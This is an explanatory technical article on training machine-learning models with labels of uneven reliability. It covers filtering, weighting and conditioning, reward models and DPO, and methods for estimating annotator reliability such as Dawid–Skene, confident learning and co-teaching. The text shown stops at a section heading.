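# Filtering, weighting or conditioning: how to train on labels of uneven reliability

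## What filtering, weighting and conditioning do with unreliable labels

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, a record of the output the model should produce. Labels come from paid annotators, users who click a thumbs-up button, doctors, programs that check code style and, increasingly, other models. These sources have very different error rates, and a large training set usually mixes them.

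A developer who has some idea which labels are doubtful can filter, weight or condition. Filtering removes the doubtful examples before training. Weighting keeps them but reduces their influence. Conditioning keeps them at full weight and tells the model how good each example is, so that users can later ask for outputs like the good ones. The same choice arises in image classification, in training chatbots on human judgements, in selecting web text for language models and in robotics, and each field has its own names for the options.

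### Kinds of label

The simplest label is a class, such as "dog" for a photograph or "toxic" for a comment. A demonstration is a whole output for the model to imitate, such as a person's written answer to a question or a recording of an operator steering a robot arm. Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of how developers train chatbots on human judgements. Developers therefore also use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which is better. In one pair from the survey, asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the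 second answer.

A label can also be a number that another program produces. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier, rather than annotators, to give a quality score to every sentence in the training text of a language model (a system that learns to predict the next word or word fragment).

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Nobody observes this score, so training infers it from the pairs, usually under the Bradley–Terry model. There the probability that an annotator prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

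P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training tries to reduce the loss, which for one pair is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the model gives the better response a lead of 2 and the record is correct, the loss is 0.13. If the record has the pair the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together. Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

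The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the objective that the two-stage method already uses: high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model π₀. For the model π that does best on that objective, r(x, y) equals β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

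−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

A flipped pair enters both methods at the same point, as a difference with the wrong sign.

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones, and its pattern matters at least as much as its amount. In the mildest case, every binary label has the same independent chance η, called the flip rate, of being reversed. A model whose true error rate is R then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. At a flip rate of 20%, a model that errs on 10% of cases appears to err on 26%, and a model that errs on 30% appears to err on 38%. Both apparent error rates are too high, but the better model still has the lower one. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this is why a learner that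 picks the rule with the fewest apparent errors can still succeed. However, the noise shrinks the gap between the two models from 20 points to 12, and at a flip rate of 40% the gap would be 4, so detecting it takes many more examples.

The chance of a flip is seldom the same for every record. It may depend on the correct class, as when annotators miss toxic comments more often than they flag harmless ones as toxic. It may also depend on the individual input, since hard or ambiguous examples attract more wrong labels, an observation that *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) builds on. The correct label remains the more common one for an input as long as the flip rate there is below one half. Above that rate, most of the labels are wrong, and collecting more from the same source only reinforces the mistake. Diochnos gives the example of labels produced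 by an earlier model, which may be biased on some part of the domain and mislabel it more than half the time.

Errors that share a direction in this way are systematic, and preference pairs contain them too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites work reporting that annotators who compare two responses tend to favour the assertive or rhetorically striking one. A reward model trained on a million such pairs will learn this bias very precisely.

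Some of what looks like noise is not error. Two careful annotators may weigh brevity against completeness differently, and Xu and colleagues separate this legitimate variation from carelessness, misread instructions and misclicks. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. It is hard to know how accurate that estimate of pure error is. *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which annotators explained and then re-checked their own labels, started from the observation that the field had neither a theory nor a consistent procedure for distinguishing error from plausible variation.

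Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a developer's treatment of an unexpected judgement should depend on the annotator's role. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely and treat disagreement as noise. They may instead be supplying evidence. Agreement among them then suggests accuracy on a question of fact, but on a question about community standards, the developer should measure the spread of opinion. Or they may hold some authority, as a representative sample of the public with a say in how the system behaves, so removing outliers denies some of them that say. An "annotator quality" score can therefore include a decision about whose judgement counts, even when it looks like a measurement.

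### One notation for the three strategies

Write example i as an input xᵢ, a label yᵢ and some quality metadata qᵢ. The metadata can be anything on record about how reliable or good the example is: a score, its source, the identity of the annotator. Training then minimises a weighted sum of losses,

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on a single example. For a classifier, or a language model that imitates demonstrations, ℓ is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ). For a reward model or DPO it is the loss on a pair. Plain training sets every weight to 1. When the labels are demonstrations, people call this imitation or behavioural cloning.

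Filtering sets the weight wᵢ to 1 where the quality score reaches a threshold and to 0 elsewhere. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this formulation for agents that learn from recorded behaviour. In practice, the developer deletes the rejected examples and trains on the rest more times. Korbak and colleagues, for example, discarded documents whose average score fell below a threshold and made several passes through the remaining ones to keep the total amount of training the same.

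In weighting, wᵢ can be zero or any positive number. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the reward-model loss by a reliability score, which rises with the consistency of that annotator's answers. Another common choice is wᵢ = exp(qᵢ/T), which puts nearly all the weight on the best examples when the constant T is small. Because training draws examples at random, a developer can get the same effect by drawing example i with probability proportional to wᵢ and leaving the losses unweighted. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) observe in *π*0.6*, a robotics paper, that exponentially weighted methods discard or heavily discount much of the data and amount to a form of filtered imitation.

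Conditioning leaves every weight at 1 and adds the quality metadata qᵢ as an input, so the loss becomes −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ). In a language model, the metadata usually takes the form of a control token, a marker placed before the text. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code, then started the model with the "good" marker when they used it. The reasoning goes back at least to *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), which argues that a clumsy attempt at a task is still a correct example of doing it clumsily, so a model that is given the quality of each attempt can learn from both good and bad ones.

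Robotics offers the tidiest side-by-side version. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, train models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They score each short stretch of a human demonstration by Δ, its progress towards the goal, and put the same scores to all three uses:

- For weighting, a stretch counts exp(10Δ), up to a ceiling of 2. One that loses 0.1 on the progress scale counts 0.37.
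- For filtering, the better half of the data stays and training repeats it to make up the numbers.
- For conditioning, everything stays. The scores go into five bins of equal size, each instruction carries a quality tag from 1 to 5, and at use the tag is always 5.

They also run versions of each method that score whole demonstrations instead of short stretches.

### What each strategy aims at

Suppose that a prompt has 100 recorded answers. Each answer is either A or B, and each has a rating of good or poor.

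| Rating | Answer A | Answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Poor | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Plain imitation learns the proportions in the whole dataset and gives A 40% of the time. Filtering leaves the 20 good answers, and a model that imitates those gives A 80% of the time. A conditioned model learns two distributions, 80% A under "good" and 30% A under "poor", so a user who asks for good answers also gets A 80% of the time. Weighting good answers three times as heavily as poor ones gives A a total weight of 3 × 16 + 24 = 72 and B 3 × 4 + 56 = 68, so the model gives A 51% of the time.

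Weighting therefore has a target between those of plain imitation and filtering, at a point set by the ratio. Raising the probability of A to 75% would take a ratio of 36 to 1. Whether 51% is enough depends on the model's use. A text generator that samples from its distribution would still answer B nearly half the time, but a classifier that returns the more likely label would return A, the right one, at any ratio above 8 to 3 in this example.

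It is no accident that filtering and conditioning both arrive at 80%. Filtering trains on draws from p(y | x, good). Conditioning learns p(y | x, q) for every value of q, and the user then sets q to "good". With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to fit either distribution, the two have the same target. Bayes' rule connects that target to plain imitation:

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / p(good | x).

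For answer A this is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for agents conditioned on return, the total reward that a recorded attempt earned, and interprets it as a reweighting of the recorded behaviour. In the example, conditioning in effect weights every A by 0.4, the chance that an A earns a good rating, and every B by 4/60, or about 0.07. The resulting 6-to-1 ratio is between answers, whereas the 3-to-1 scheme set a ratio between ratings.

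The equivalence holds for a two-valued rating, but on a finer scale it holds only if the filter keeps exactly the grade that the user later asks for. In both cases the model must also respond to the rating, and *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that robot and game-playing policies trained in the naive way often ignore it. A model that ignored the rating completely would be back at 40%.

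### Where filtering and conditioning part

If filtering and conditioning have the same target, they can differ only in what the model learns during training and what it retains afterwards. The filtered model estimates its 80% from 20 answers, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and never sees the other 80. The conditioned model sees all 100, but for this prompt alone the extra answers don't help, because poor answers carry no information about how the good ones divide between A and B. They help only because one network handles both ratings and many prompts. The model can learn grammar, facts and how to understand the question from poor answers, and use all of this when the user asks for a good one.

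Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare conditioning with a filter that keeps the top fraction ρ of N recorded attempts. Filtering trains on ρN attempts, while conditioning trains on all N. But the conditioned model has to learn a more complex function that covers behaviour at every level of quality, which may require a larger model and cancel some of the benefit of the extra data. They expect conditioning to do better when the low-scoring attempts still contain useful information about the task. If those attempts are mostly junk, their argument gives little reason to prefer conditioning.

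Filtering and conditioning both give the model little basis for answering a prompt well when the data contains no good answers to it. Filtering removes the prompt from training, so the model must rely on what it learned from other prompts. Conditioning keeps the prompt but never pairs it with "good", so the model has to extrapolate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove guarantees for both methods, but these require the desired level of quality to occur in the data with some minimum probability.

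Conditioning also leaves open a decision that filtering settles before training. The user can ask for a different grade, or push beyond the good examples by combining the model's predictions with and without the condition. Amin and colleagues give the rule, in which the new distribution is proportional to

p(y | x) × [p(y | x, good) / p(y | x)]^k.

With k = 0 this is plain imitation, and with k = 1 it is the conditioned answer. With k = 2 the share of A in the example rises to 96%, well above anything in the recorded data. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) stresses that the user can set this strength when running the model, without retraining it. Whether 96% is better than 80% depends on whether the raters had good reason to prefer A, since the exponent amplifies their mistakes along with their judgement. A model that can answer under the label "poor"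 can still give poor answers, which a filtered model may never have learned to do.

### Whose label to ask for

It is obvious which rating to request from a text generator, because the rating describes the output. The choice is less obvious for classifiers and reward models, whose quality metadata often describes where a label came from. A new comment or response has no annotator, so someone has to decide what metadata to give the model.

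When the model is used, the developer can condition it on a trusted source or average over all sources. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, consider an annotator who labels at random. A network that sees the annotator's identity during training can attribute the randomness to that annotator instead of distorting its representation of the inputs to fit it. The identity is missing at use, so the network has to average its predictions over annotators: p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x).

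This average is the same distribution that plain training aims at. In the 100-answer example, averaging over the two ratings in their recorded proportions gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Averaging also brings back the random annotator's noise in the same way. Any benefit must therefore come from better internal features that the network learned during training. Collier and colleagues think this benefit is real, but Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, see little theoretical reason to expect it.

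The developer can also choose a different average. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the model predicts how each annotator would label an input, and the developer allots jury seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system draws many juries of that composition and returns a summary of their verdicts. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) models demographic groups instead of individuals. Its toxicity classifier takes as input both the annotator's group and the group that a comment is about. Weights set when the classifier is used determine how much each group's view counts, so a platform can give priority to the people a comment targets.

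A reward model can account for annotator reliability without the developer having to name an annotator at use. In a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that Liu and colleagues describe, annotator a prefers y⁺ with probability σ(bₐ[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]), where bₐ measures that annotator's reliability. If bₐ = 0, the annotator chooses at random and the pair has no effect on the scores. All annotators share a single r, which the developer uses to score responses. The model assumes that everyone ranks responses the same way and differs only in how reliably they report that ranking.

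## How the reliability of labels and annotators is estimated

Filtering, weighting and conditioning all need quality metadata, but for most examples nobody knows the correct label. Developers therefore have to estimate reliability by comparing the recorded label with something else: an answer they already know, another person's label, the same person's second attempt or a model's prediction. None of these comparisons can detect an error that appears in both the label and what it is compared with.

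### Test questions and expert checks

The most direct method is to mix questions with known answers into an annotator's work and count the correct replies. This gives only a rough estimate. If an annotator gets 80 out of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%, a range that includes both good and mediocre annotators. Test questions need undisputed answers, so they tend to be easy, and an annotator who does well on them can still do badly on ambiguous items. Annotators who learn to recognise the test questions can also make an effort only on those.

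Preference pairs rarely have an undisputed answer. A developer can ask an expert to judge a sample of the annotator's pairs again, but this measures the annotator against the expert's preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many pairs such a check needs. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability c and otherwise picks at random, and a careful judgement is like a random draw from the population's preferences. When the population divides 60 to 40 on each pair, a fully careful annotator agrees with an equally careful expert on 52% of pairs, and an annotator who is careful only 80% of the time agrees on 51.6%. When the population divides 95 to 5, the two figures are 90.5% and 82.4%, and a modest sample is enough to tell the annotators apart.

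Real datasets contain many close calls. An expert would have to check between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator to keep the risk of a wrong verdict reasonably low in three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined. This is a best case, because it assumes the expert knows how the population divides on every pair. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford this much checking could hire the experts as annotators instead.

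### Repeated questions

The same study recommends instead showing annotators some of their own pairs a second time. In its model, a careful annotator still guesses on a small share δ of pairs, so the two answers match with probability 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/2, where c is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. With δ at 10%, a fully careful annotator repeats the earlier answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. This nine-point gap does not depend on how the population divides. In the study's calculations, repeated questions did better than the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on datasets with many close calls.

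The advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer response is careless but consistent. Swapping the order of the responses would catch an annotator who always clicks on the left, but not this one. The second is that δ is the same for every pair. A careful person who finds two responses almost equally good may well choose differently the second time, which the test would count as carelessness. Repeated questions measure consistency, which is necessary for reliable labels but doesn't guarantee correct ones.

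### Agreement between annotators

When several people label the same items, a developer can measure how often they agree. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) lists the weaknesses of this measure. Annotators who share a bias make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement score, and two people who always answered a yes-or-no question wrongly would agree perfectly.

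Correcting for chance agreement creates a different problem when one class dominates. Suppose that two annotators are each right on 90% of items, independently of each other, so that they agree on 82%. If the two classes are equally common, chance would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, is then 0.64. If 95% of the items belong to one class, chance would produce 76% agreement and kappa drops to 0.25, although both annotators are as accurate as before.

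Agreement between models needs the same caution. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system that generates preference data automatically, reports a test in which people and language models judged 300 pairs of responses. The people agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and the models more than 90%. The models may have been more careful, or they may have made more of the same mistakes, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement rate alone.

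Some developers filter labels by agreement before they publish a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people score each pair of responses, with positive scores favouring one response and negative scores the other, and averaged the three scores that agreed most. If five annotators gave scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, this rule would keep the first three and record a 2 after rounding. The average of all five is 0. A user of the finished dataset would see a fairly strong preference even though the annotators had split three to two.

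### The Dawid–Skene procedure

An agreement rate also fails to show which of two disagreeing annotators is at fault. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, met this problem in medicine, where several doctors had taken the same patients' histories and nobody knew the true answers. Their solution estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together:

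1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Work out how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class.
3. Use these rates to calculate, for every item, the probability of each possible true label.
4. Go back to step 2, but count each item towards each class in proportion to its probability. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

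In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to class k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁(l₁ | k) × θ₂(l₂ | k) × …,

where πₖ is the share of class k in the data, lₐ is the label that annotator a gave, and θₐ(lₐ | k) is how often that annotator gives that label to items of class k.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal have each labelled ten comments.

| Comments | Ann | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
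| 1–3 | toxic | toxic | harmless | toxic |
| 4–6 | toxic | harmless | toxic | toxic |
| 7–9 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 10 | toxic | harmless | harmless | harmless |

If we guess each comment's label by majority vote, six comments are toxic and four are harmless. By those guesses, Ann flagged all six toxic comments and one of the four harmless ones. Ben and Cal each flagged only three of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones.

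Ann flagged comment 10, but Ben and Cal did not. If the comment is toxic, Ann was right and the other two missed it, which gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. If it is harmless, Ann raised a false alarm and the other two were right, which gives 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.10. The probability that it is toxic is therefore 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 60%, so one round has overturned a two-to-one vote that the comment was harmless. Ben and Cal miss half of all toxic comments, so their failure to flag this one is only weak evidence that it is harmless.

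The next two rounds raise the figure to 83% and then 93%, and later rounds bring it closer to 100%. Ten comments are too few to justify such confidence. The estimates have converged on a solution in which Ann never makes a mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to every count to stabilise the estimates, but with so few labels the result is still fragile.

A full set of rates for each annotator is more useful than a single accuracy figure. If someone marks 90% of comments as harmless regardless of content, their labels cancel out in step 3. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, as long as not too many annotators are always wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the procedure to crowd workers' labels for the sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per sentence. It produced high-confidence labels for most sentences, even for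 words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional annotation.

The procedure depends on the assumption, stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), that annotators err independently given the true label. If most annotators share a bias, the procedure treats their shared mistakes as independent evidence and underestimates the reliability of anyone who avoided them. Some items are also harder for everyone. GLAD, an extension that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, allows for this by setting the chance of a correct label to σ(ability × easiness). An annotator with an ability of 2 then has an 88% chance of correctly labeling an item with an easiness of 1, and a 62% chance for an item with an easiness of 0.25.

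Annotators can also be models. *BayesPath* (2026) applies the procedure to a model that classifies tissue slides, treating its predictions on different views of a slide as votes. The method recovered the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without any true labels. All the votes on a slide together count as one, so that repeated predictions by the same model are not treated as independent.

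### A model's loss and confidence

Most training examples have only one label, but a model's predictions can substitute for a second annotator's. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so a wrong label often has a high loss early in training. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors that use this tendency. The most reliable one averages the model's predictions over all of training and measures how far the recorded class scores below the highest-scoring alternative.

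Each detector had to flag exactly as many labels as the dataset had errors, so it flagged one correct label for every error it missed. When the errors were random and spread evenly over the classes of two standard image datasets, the best detectors missed 6% to 9% of them. With real labelling mistakes, in photographs of everyday objects, clothing and food, the best detector for each dataset missed 13% to 33%.

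Confident learning estimates which labels are wrong, how many there are, and which classes are mislabeled as which others. It produces a joint table with recorded labels as rows and true labels as columns. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) first train the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every prediction comes from a model that never saw the example. They then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model assigns to that class on examples labeled with it.

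Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf". A photograph labeled "dog" gets probabilities of 0.35 for dog and 0.65 for wolf. Only wolf reaches its threshold, so the method adds the photograph to the table as a wolf labeled "dog". Another photograph with the same label gets 0.45 for dog and 0.55 for wolf. Neither reaches its threshold, so the method doesn't count it, although a simpler rule that flagged every disagreement would have included it. The method then scales each row of the table to match the total number of photographs with that label. If 1,000 photographs are labeled "dog" and the method counted 720 dogs and 80 wolves among them, it estimates 900 dogs and 100 wolves. A developer who wants to filter can then remove the 100 photographs with the lowest probability of being a dog.

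Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this as reasonable for many datasets, since annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. But they are also more likely to mislabel a blurred leopard than a sharp one, and blurred pictures are hard for the model to classify whether or not their labels are correct. The method therefore confuses hard examples with mislabeled ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a test in which 19.7% of the labels were wrong and the method flagged 22.9%. About a quarter of the flagged labels were correct. The method also flagged 4.6% of the labels in CIFAR-100, an image dataset, when no errors had been added. Some of those flags may be right, because the original labels contain a few errors.

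The opposite failure, missing bad labels, can be worse. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every label in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents and then ran confident learning on its 40,000 test pages, using eleven models. The review found 11.8% of the test labels wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of its flags were right, and they covered only 10% to 23% of the bad labels, with the most accurate model finding the fewest.

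A likely explanation is that many of the errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 documents that the reviewers moved out of the "letter" category, 3,253 were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" will learn to call such memos letters, and its predictions will then agree with the wrong labels. Confidence is therefore much better at detecting random mistakes than consistent ones. Some of these errors may be differences of definition, however, because the original dataset came without category definitions and the reviewers had to write their own.

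Having people check the examples a model flags as mislabeled can remove false alarms, but it cannot find errors the model missed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had five people review each flagged example it checked, and counted it as an error only if fewer than three agreed with the recorded label.

### Votes of several reward models

The same approach works for preference pairs. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, with the pairs in a different random order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that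 the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the label that said otherwise.

To find out whether a negative lead means a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs and sorted these by lead into groups of 500. The recorded label matched GPT-4's choice for 96% of the pairs in the group with the largest lead, 54% in the group nearest to zero and 16% in the group with the most negative lead. The lead clearly helps identify wrong labels, but GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for people. The ten models are also far from independent, because they learned from the same labels. If the annotators favoured long answers, all ten models will probably do so too, and a correct label that goes against this bias will look like a mistake. A considered preference held by a minority of annotators will also look like a mistake.

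### The rationality parameter

Training a reward model can also estimate how reliable each annotator is, using the variant of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference between two scores by the annotator's reliability bₐ. Researchers often call this number the rationality parameter and write it as β, which is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a penalty in DPO. An annotator with a lower β makes noisier choices. If the better response scores 2 points higher, the annotator has an 88% chance of choosing it at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 55% at β = 0.1. Training can estimate the scores and the β values together, but the predictions depend only on β times the difference between two scores. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1.

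In this model, an annotator with a low β struggles with close calls but still gets obvious cases right. At β = 0.5 and a lead of 10, the error rate is below 1%. An annotator who instead flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs without reading them will get 10% of the obvious cases wrong. A β estimated from this annotator's answers will fit neither the careful judgements nor the careless ones.

A single β per annotator is also not enough when reliability varies by topic. Suppose a nurse has a β of 2 on medical questions and 0.2 on legal ones. When the better response leads by 1, the nurse chooses it 88% of the time in medicine and 55% of the time in law. With an even mix of the two, the average is about 72%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.9. Weighting by that figure would give the medical judgements too little influence and the legal ones, which are close to guesses, far too much. *Scalable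 Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's knowledge allows them to judge each comparison. In its test, with annotators who were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

Finer estimates, such as one per topic, need more labels per person than most datasets have. In the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, or about seven per topic if spread evenly over ten topics. Even a single estimate per annotator can be unstable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene procedure to MultiPref, a dataset of about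 10,000 preference pairs, to obtain weights for a training method called RGPO. Most of the 227 annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled so little, according to the researchers, and a filter set at that threshold would have removed them.

### What datasets record about their annotators

When there are too few labels to judge individual annotators, a developer may rely on what is known about the labels' source, such as whether the annotators were experts or crowd workers, which company hired them, or their age and country. A source's average reliability does not show which of its labels are wrong. Demographic data is an even weaker guide. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose between two actions in each of a series of scenarios, and every demographic group was about equally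 likely to choose actions that displayed a given trait. This result concerns preferences rather than accuracy, and it may not apply to subjects such as toxicity. Developers can also use annotator metadata to correct an unrepresentative sample afterwards, which is why Xu and colleagues want datasets to include it.

Estimating individual reliability requires knowing which labels came from the same person. MultiPref publishes this and, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), also records how long each judgement took and whether the preference was clear or slight. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators. It originally contained only their average scores, and its developers added the individual scores later. Huang and colleagues say that many open preference datasets omit annotator identities, but they give no count.

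To use HelpSteer2 anyway, they treated each position in the list of scores as one annotator, so every score listed third was attributed to "annotator 3". The six positions received reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70 and differed in their scoring habits, so position seems to carry some information. But a position may not correspond to one person, and a developer cannot use its reliability score to decide whom to retrain or whose labels to remove.

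Comparing annotators requires several labels on the same item as well as the annotators' identities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in some open datasets, diverse annotators each rate a different set of responses. Companies often disclose even less about their own data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers publish, found no information in Google's first Gemini report about how the company trained or screened its annotators. For data like this, outside researchers can use only methods that rely on the labels alone, such as those based on a model's confidence or the votes of reward models. These methods are the most likely to miss a bias that the annotators share.

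## The case for filtering

Given enough training, large neural networks will memorise almost any set of labels, even random ones. They can therefore still memorise a wrong label whose weight has been reduced. Filtering deletes the wrong label, so it can do no harm however long training lasts.

Filtering is also simple and usually takes little compute. It does not change the model or the loss, so it works with almost any training method, and a smaller dataset takes less time to train on. People can also inspect the rejected examples. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) points out that methods which only make a model robust to noise do not show which labels are wrong, whereas filtering produces a cleaned dataset that others can reuse. For similar reasons, developers filter web text for quality and remove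 dangerous material before they train a language model.

### Why early loss reveals wrong labels

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of cats, of which 800 are labelled "cat" and 200 are labelled as various other animals. The correct labels all push the network to associate the features that cats share, such as the shape of their ears, with the label "cat". The wrong labels push it in many different directions. To fit them, the network has to learn details that distinguish individual photographs, which takes longer.

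Early in training, a network might give a typical cat photograph a 70% probability of being a cat and a 3% probability of being a dog. If the recorded label is "cat", the loss is 0.36. If it is "dog", the loss is 3.5. After enough further training, the network predicts every recorded label with near certainty, so both losses are close to zero and no longer help to identify the wrong label.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses these two stages mathematically and tests the analysis on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy on mislabeled training images, measured against their recorded labels, first fell, as expected if it was learning their true classes, and then rose to 100%. A developer can stop training before the early stage ends, or use the losses from that stage to decide which examples to remove.

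### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, turned the second idea into an algorithm that became a standard point of comparison. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 examples and calculate both networks' losses on each one.
2. For each network, select the examples with the lowest losses and set the rest aside.
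3. Update network A on the examples selected for B, and B on the examples selected for A.
4. Increase the share set aside from zero at the start to the estimated noise rate by the tenth pass through the data, then keep it there.

If 45% of the labels are wrong, the algorithm uses all 128 examples at first, about 99 by the fifth pass and 70 from the tenth pass on. Reducing the number gradually gives the networks time to learn the common patterns before their losses have much influence on which examples are kept.

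The networks exchange examples because a single network would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. Once it had fitted a wrong label, the mislabeled example would have a low loss, and the network would keep selecting it. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's, but not the ones they share.

Han and colleagues added errors to the CIFAR-10 training labels and measured accuracy on correctly labeled test images:

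| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all other classes | 76.3% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all other classes | 48.9% | 74.0% |
| 45%, each class mistaken for one other | 49.5% | 72.6% |

The gains are large, but the algorithm was given the true noise rate. With 100 classes, each mislabeled as one other class 45% of the time, accuracy rose only from 32.0% to 34.8%. A rival method, which estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and corrects for it, did better than co-teaching at 20% noise, with 84.6% accuracy, but scored only 6.6% in the last case in the table.

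Researchers have since applied co-teaching to preference pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models select low-loss pairs for each other, and *TREND* (2025) does the same with three. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still includes co-teaching among the methods it compares.

### When low loss misleads

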